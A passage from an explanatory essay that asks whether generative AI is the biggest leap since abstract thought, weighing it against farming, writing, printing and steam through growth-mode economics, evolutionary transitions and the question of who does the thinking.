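The population explanation has critics, including Klein. It is hard to test because archaeologists often estimate ancient populations from the number of sites and objects they find, which is also what the explanation is meant to account for. The social customs that connect groups, such as kinship systems and shared rituals, are also products of cumulative culture. Sterelny and Hiscock conclude that contact and culture developed together, so neither simply caused the other.

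### The wait for farming and writing

Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,300 years ago. On every account, both came long after abstract thought began, though the length of the gap depends on when one dates that beginning.

| Possible starting point | Years ago | Years until farming | Years until writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein's genetic change | 50,000 | 38,000 | about 45,000 |
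| Harari's Cognitive Revolution | 70,000 | 58,000 | about 65,000 |
| Mixing of pigments in Africa | 100,000 | 88,000 | about 95,000 |
| Ochre use in Kenya | 295,000 | 283,000 | about 290,000 |

Even on the shortest estimate, the time between the emergence of abstract thought and the start of farming is more than three times as long as the period since farming began. Modern humans spread out of Africa and displaced the other human species before they farmed, which took about 30,000 years on Tattersall's dates. Abstract thought may have helped them do this, but so may larger numbers and better weapons.

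Part of the delay probably had causes other than human ability. The last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, and its cold, unstable climate may have made farming impractical. Large joint projects also seem to have come late. Sterelny and Hiscock note that all known evidence of big fish traps, elaborate game drives and boats that needed hundreds of person-days of skilled work dates from after the ice age.

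People in ice age Germany carved signs with some features of writing long before the first known writing system. *Symbols found carved into 40,000-year-old artifacts may be precursor to writing* (Prisco, 2026) describes an analysis of about 3,000 crosses, dots, notches and lines on 260 objects, most of them around 40,000 years old. The sequences were statistically as complex and information-dense as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the Mesopotamian script that led to the first known writing system. The carvers seem to have followed rules, since they put crosses on tools and animal figures but never on human figures.

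This doesn't mean that the signs recorded speech. The same mark often appears several times in a row, which is unusual in spoken language, and nobody knows what the signs meant. Mesopotamian officials developed their script about 35,000 years later to keep accounts of grain, animals and labour, a need that foragers in ice-age Germany did not have.

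## Is generative AI a comparable leap?

Abstract thought came tens of thousands of years before farming and writing, while the public has had chatbots like ChatGPT only since November 2022. Because generative AI has hardly any record to compare, whether it is a comparable leap depends on what counts as a leap.

Nobody prominent seems to have called generative AI "the biggest leap since abstract thought" in those words. The closest well-known scheme is Harari's. BusinessTech's *In contemplation of Sapiens* (2026) summarises it as a Cognitive Revolution, which brought complex language, abstract thought and large-scale cooperation, followed by the agricultural and scientific revolutions. Adding AI to this list and ranking it above the agricultural and scientific revolutions would amount to calling it the biggest leap since abstract thought.

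### Fire, printing and the Industrial Revolution

Comparisons vary widely. Pichai's remark about fire and electricity dates from 2018, before chatbots worked well. In early 2023, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher wrote in The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* that nothing had shaken up human thinking so much since the invention of printing, and that the challenge was the largest since the start of the Enlightenment. Mounk compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. A blog post, *We're Still Underestimating What AI Really Means* (2025), claims both that AI is a historic leap and that people underestimate it. It calls the present perhaps "one of the most significant moments in history" because a non-biological form of intelligent life is emerging.

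Kissinger and his co-authors were writing about how people think, so the steam engine is hardly relevant to their comparison. The claim that generative AI is the biggest leap since abstract thought covers leaps of every kind. It could still be true if generative AI were a smaller leap than abstract thought, provided it were bigger than farming, writing, printing, science and industry. Similarly, a town's heaviest snowfall since 1963 can be lighter than the one in 1963.

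The claim can mean at least three things. One is that generative AI has *already* changed human life more than anything since abstract thought. For that to be true, its effects so far would have to be larger than everything that farming, writing, printing, science and industry have done.

The claim that generative AI is the biggest leap since abstract thought may instead mean that it is a new *kind* of thing, as abstract thought was. This reading assumes that no earlier tool did what generative AI does, and that a leap is big because it is new in kind.

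Or they may mean that generative AI will *eventually* matter more than anything since abstract thought. For that to happen, AI must keep improving or spreading, its abilities must have huge effects, and the systems responsible must still count as generative AI. If researchers invent a quite different method in 2040 and it transforms the world, today's chatbots would be only partly responsible.

### Growth modes

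Economic growth is the most concrete measure. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth fit estimates of world output over two million years well. Each period, or growth mode, has its own doubling time. The last row of the table assumes that the next jump between modes is as large as one of the previous two.

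| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11.6% |
| A next mode, if it is 144 to 246 times faster | 9 to 16 days | (astronomical) |

The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson's model treats the present economy as still a mixture of farming and industry, with a doubling time that would approach 6.3 years as industry took over completely. Open Philanthropy notes that world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short message to a mailing list, uses a doubling time of 15 years for the current mode and gives a much wider range for the next one, from one month to four years.

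Even a four-year doubling time would mean growth of about 19% a year, just below the range that Cotra used to define transformative AI. The scenario that Clark presented to the IMF falls short of that, since American growth of roughly 9% a year doubles output in eight years. The median economist expects 3.5% growth after rapid AI progress, which doubles output in 20 years, about the present pace. A new growth mode would also have to last. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred, or roughly eight doublings, during each of Hanson's modes, so one decade of very fast growth would not be enough to establish a new one.

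The same arithmetic suggests that a new mode should begin soon, regardless of AI. Eight doublings of 15 years each take 120 years, and Hanson wrote in 1998 that the current mode had lasted about a century. But he had only two earlier transitions to draw on, to farming and to industry, and he called the implication weak.

In his model, the transition to farming was sharp because farming largely replaced foraging, while the transition to industry was smoother because industry complemented farming. This suggests that AI would bring a more abrupt change if it mostly replaces human workers than if it mostly helps them.

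Hanson's model fits poorly with the claim that generative AI is the biggest leap since abstract thought, because abstract thought doesn't appear in the model. A single foraging mode runs from two million years ago until farming, with no new mode at 50,000, 70,000 or 100,000 years ago. Measured by growth, the great leaps are farming and industry, and generative AI would have to increase growth more than either did.

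How much AI would have to speed up growth to match industry depends on how fast the economy was growing before industry. If industry cut the doubling time from 909 years to 19, it made growth about 48 times faster, and AI would have to cut the doubling time to about five months to match it. Growth of 30% a year, which Davidson calls explosive, would fall far short. But if growth had already reached 0.3% a year before industry, as in the record that Open Philanthropy published with Davidson's analysis, industry sped it up only tenfold, and growth of 30% a year would match that.

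Some researchers doubt that there were separate growth modes at all. Open Philanthropy describes growth that has, on average, sped up as the economy has grown. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the next three take 500, 250 and 125 years, and all the doublings, however many there are, fit within 2,000 years. Such a curve reaches infinity at a definite date, so it has to fail at some point. But if it described the past correctly, farming and industry would be stretches of one long acceleration, and AI could be the next stretch rather than a break with the past.

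The ancient data can't settle this. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a growth modeller commented that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to informal debate. The data could also hide a change in the pace of growth when abstract thought emerged. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, it is unclear how much weight such trends deserve in predictions, or whether the long acceleration is a better guide than the slower growth of recent decades.

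### Major evolutionary transitions

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described eight "major transitions" in evolution, such as the origin of chromosomes and of many-celled organisms. They looked mainly for changes in how living things store and pass on information. They also noted that after a transition, things that used to reproduce independently can reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. For example, the ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria, but mitochondria now reproduce only inside cells.

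The last transition on their list was from primate societies to human societies, through language. Language changed how people pass on information, but it did not merge them into a larger organism that reproduces as a unit. Many biologists therefore now separate the two criteria. *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity* classes language and the genetic code as changes in information only. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) adds that the framework was never meant as a list of especially important innovations, so an innovation that doesn't qualify may still be a large leap.

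Generative AI arguably meets the information criterion. A language model stores patterns from a very large amount of text as numbers and uses them to produce new text, which no library does. But writing let information outlive the people who knew it, and printing made it cheap to copy. Both meet the criterion at least as clearly as AI does, so it can't show that AI is a bigger leap than either.

The criterion about reproduction is much harder to meet. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes how outside conditions can turn separate organisms into a unit on which natural selection acts. In one experiment, researchers put red and green bacteria together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mix, which looked yellow, and used each of them to start two new ones.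 After 35 rounds, yellow communities remained because selection among whole communities had outweighed selection among cells. When the researchers instead picked the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over.

Rainey thinks something similar could happen to people and AI. Suppose a society required everyone to carry an AI device, and each child's device started with a copy of the parents' algorithms. Families whose members and AI worked well together might have more surviving children, who would inherit both their parents' traits and the algorithms. He considers such transitions "imminently realizable" and worries that somebody could bring one about for malicious purposes. But each round of selection would take a human generation, so at 25 years per generation, 35 rounds would take almost 900 years.

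Today's AI systems don't work like this. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes three possible routes: AI systems could last for a long time and influence human evolution without reproducing, they could form their own evolving lineages and enter partnerships with people, or children could inherit AI as part of their development. He says today's language models broadly fit the first route, which produces no new individual. A chatbot that serves millions of unrelated people is more like a shared environment than an inherited organ.

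Two Google executives, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, use a lower standard in *AI Is Evolving*, arguing that modern society is already a superorganism because few of us could survive alone in the woods. On that view, the transition came before AI, and language models draw on the collective intelligence it produced. The ecologist Yohay Carmel's work, discussed in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, points to the gap in this argument. People have become very dependent on one another, but that doesn't make a society reproduce, and individuals still have children in the ordinary way.

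According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, a transition is more than an important novelty because it changes what can evolve afterwards. Chromosomes, for example, may have spread simply because they kept useful genes together, yet they later made complicated networks of genes possible. A transition can therefore look unimpressive when it begins, and an impressive novelty may lead nowhere. By this standard, AI's present performance matters less than whether it opens up developments that people could not have reached without it, and finding that out will take a long time.

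### Who does the thinking

For some people who call generative AI a comparable leap, the fact that something other than a person now writes, argues and solves problems matters more than growth or evolution. Cambria and colleagues give the fullest version of this view. They use "cognitive decentering" to mean that people lose their supposed place as the most intelligent beings because abilities such as reasoning and creative thinking can exist outside biology. Their argument requires only that machines perform, whether or not they are conscious. They think this decentering will feel more personal than earlier ones, such as the discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun, because people meet AI in their daily work, whereas few ever had to act on that discovery.

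Machines have long been taking over mental work. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) gives the examples of the abacus, which replaced some mental arithmetic, and the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person who woke workers in the morning. If each of these displaced human thinking, generative AI is the latest technology to do so.

The best reply is that the earlier devices each did one job, whereas a chatbot can explain the history of alarm clocks, write a poem about one and suggest why one has stopped. The New Atlantis' *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* points out that no set of minor changes would let a self-driving car's software direct air traffic or pass a medical school entrance test, while the design behind chatbots promises this kind of flexibility. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika similarly note that in 2025 a human expert could still beat AI in almost any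 field, but no single person had the same breadth of skills.

Generative AI does seem new in this respect, but it is only loosely comparable to abstract thought. Abstract thought gave humans a new ability, whereas generative AI mostly gives existing abilities to a new kind of system. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that it may also achieve things people had not managed, but with concepts and methods they would recognise.

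Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher thought AI was new in a different way. They wrote that Enlightenment science advanced in steps that other people could test and learn, while AI produces answers without showing how it found them. Human knowledge could therefore grow faster than human understanding. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's views about technology, it named only one real title, with the wrong date, so at the time there was reason to doubt the knowledge too. Protein structures, which they also mention, are a better example of their point. Cambria and colleagues note that the AI system AlphaFold takes hours to predict structures that would take human teams months or years to work out. But a correct prediction doesn't explain why the protein folds as it does.

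It is also unclear how much thinking has moved from people to machines. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, the psychologist-linguist Shi (2026) distinguishes five levels of integration between people and AI. At the lowest, someone uses AI for a task and could stop without changing any habits. At the next, which Shi considers common today, AI finds and organises information while the person still sets the goals and judges the results. At the highest, which Shi classes as "not established", a person and an AI system would share memories that each could revise and that would guide the person's plans and feelings.

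Cambria and colleagues propose measuring the shift by comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, recording how often people defer to AI when unsure, and following users for years to see whether they lose skills. Without such data, "decentering" mainly describes a change in how people see themselves. Such a change can be profound without being the biggest leap since abstract thought. Copernicus, for example, changed how people saw their place in the universe, but the plough did more to change how most people lived.

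### Five leaps compared

The table compares generative AI with abstract thought and three later inventions. "Dependence" lists the earlier leaps that each one needed.

| Leap | Reach | Speed | Effect on growth | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract thought | Everyone | Many thousands of years, with local losses | None visible in Hanson's model | None of the others |
| Writing | Most adults, but only since the 20th century | About 5,000 years | Hard to separate from farming | Abstract thought, language, farming |
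| Printing | First Europe, then the world | Decades across Europe, centuries elsewhere | Faster growth of cities that had presses | Writing |
| Steam power | First Britain, then most of the world | About a century | Large but late | Metalworking, mining, some science |
| Generative AI | Hundreds of millions of users, a small share of work tasks | A few years | None clearly visible in national output | All of the above, plus electricity and computers |

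Generative AI has spread far faster than earlier leaps such as writing. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within days, while writing took about five thousand years to reach most adults. Earlier inventions account for part of this speed, because people already had phones, internet connections and the ability to read, and OpenAI only had to put up a website. Fast adoption also doesn't show that a leap is large, since popular songs spread quickly too.

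Reach is harder to compare. Many people have used a chatbot, but abstract thought is part of nearly everything people do. Writing affects even people who can't read, because they live under written laws and use money tracked in written accounts. Generative AI may already have similar indirect effects, for instance through software it helped write, but nobody has a good measure of them.

National totals can miss a technology's effect on growth. Economists had found no trace of printing in aggregate figures, but in 2011 the economist Jeremiah Dittmar found that European cities that had printing presses by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without them. Steam is the closest comparison for people who expect generative AI to affect growth only after a delay. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calculated in 2004 that steam added little to British growth before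 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after James Watt's improved engine of 1769.

The last column raises the problem of how to assign credit. If a leap gets credit for everything it later made possible, generative AI can never be bigger than writing, because AI needed text to train on and everything it achieves would also count for writing. For the claim that generative AI is the biggest leap to have a chance, we have to compare what each leap *added* to a world that already had the earlier ones. This is also a fairer way to judge steam, since nobody would call it a smaller leap than iron smelting merely because engines need iron.

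### Models learn from human text

Critics can also object that generative AI depends on earlier leaps. A language model learns from what people have written, so its apparent thinking may be rearranged human thinking. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher similarly argued that printing spread a wealth of new thought, while AI distils what already exists. They also worried that learning from AI's changing output instead of human writing could distort what people know.

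But learning from others doesn't prevent anyone from having new ideas. Isaac Newton learned mathematics from books and went on to develop calculus. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika see the dependence as a strength, because a system that learns from millions of people can have more breadth than any one of them. Newer models also learn by trial and error, and where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics, they can find answers that don't appear in any text.

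The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, regards building these models as one of the most ambitious scientific experiments in history, and looks to it for lessons about how useful language is for thinking. If much of what we call intelligence can be acquired from language alone, that would be a discovery about language as much as about machines. Some of the credit for the models' abilities would then belong to the people who first developed language.

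The objection does limit the claim that generative AI is a new kind of thing. Generative AI is less of an independent beginning than abstract thought was, because it started from an existing library of abstract thought. It may still be the first artefact that can do general work with words and symbols, and this more modest claim is defensible. But the first of a kind need not be the biggest leap; Sputnik was the first artificial object in orbit, and few people would rank it above the steam engine.

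### Their effects are a few years old

Generative AI has had little time to take effect, which is a more damaging objection to the claim that it has *already* outdone everything since abstract thought. Farming feeds about eight billion people, and industry multiplied their incomes. Generative AI has attracted a lot of money and helped with a small share of work tasks, but it has had no clear effect on national output. Its most important effects may not show up in economic statistics, but they would still have to exceed those of writing, which include law, science and recorded history. The claim about what AI has already done is false on all three measures.

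The same objection does not weaken the claim about the future. An observer in 1775 could have said, correctly, that Watt's engine had changed almost nothing so far. But a slow start is not evidence of later importance either. In 1783, the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon drew huge crowds in France, and an observer who judged by excitement might well have expected balloons to matter more than engines.

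If generative AI makes office work cheaper and then stops improving, it will rank below industrialization. It will resemble the light bulb, which Baily and colleagues use in their comparison as an invention that raised growth only for a while. To rank above industrialization, generative AI probably has to speed up invention in medicine, energy and materials as well as in software and mathematics.

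### People overrate their own time

The remaining objection is that people tend to believe they live at a turning point. Sigmund Freud, for example, described three blows to human vanity and thought the third, which came from his own work, was probably the most wounding. Cambria and colleagues took the idea of decentering from his account, and Hinton is among the researchers who now add AI as a fourth blow. Pichai, Schmidt, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika have all held senior posts at Google. People who have spent years on a technology may know best what it can do, but they are likely to overrate its place in history.

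Simple arithmetic seems to support the objection. About 2,000 human generations have lived in the past 50,000 years. If the biggest leap of that period were equally likely to occur in any generation, the chance of it occurring in ours would be 1 in 2,000.

But a great leap is more likely in a generation with more people to make it, and more people are alive now than ever before. They make up about 7% of everyone ever born. If the chance of a great leap is proportional to the number of people who might make it, the starting probability is about 1 in 14. That is still low, but it takes much less evidence to overcome.

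People have also missed real turning points. Malthus published his theory in 1798, almost thirty years after Watt patented his steam engine, in Britain, where industrial growth would soon disprove it.

The bias is therefore a reason to start with a low probability and to discount grand comparisons by people who build AI, but it can't show that generative AI will be minor. If the comparison is about size, only the claim about the future is still open, and growth figures don't yet show any sign of the change it would require. World output would have to double every few years instead of about every twenty, and continue to do so for decades, or AI would have to change human life just as much in some way that output doesn't measure.
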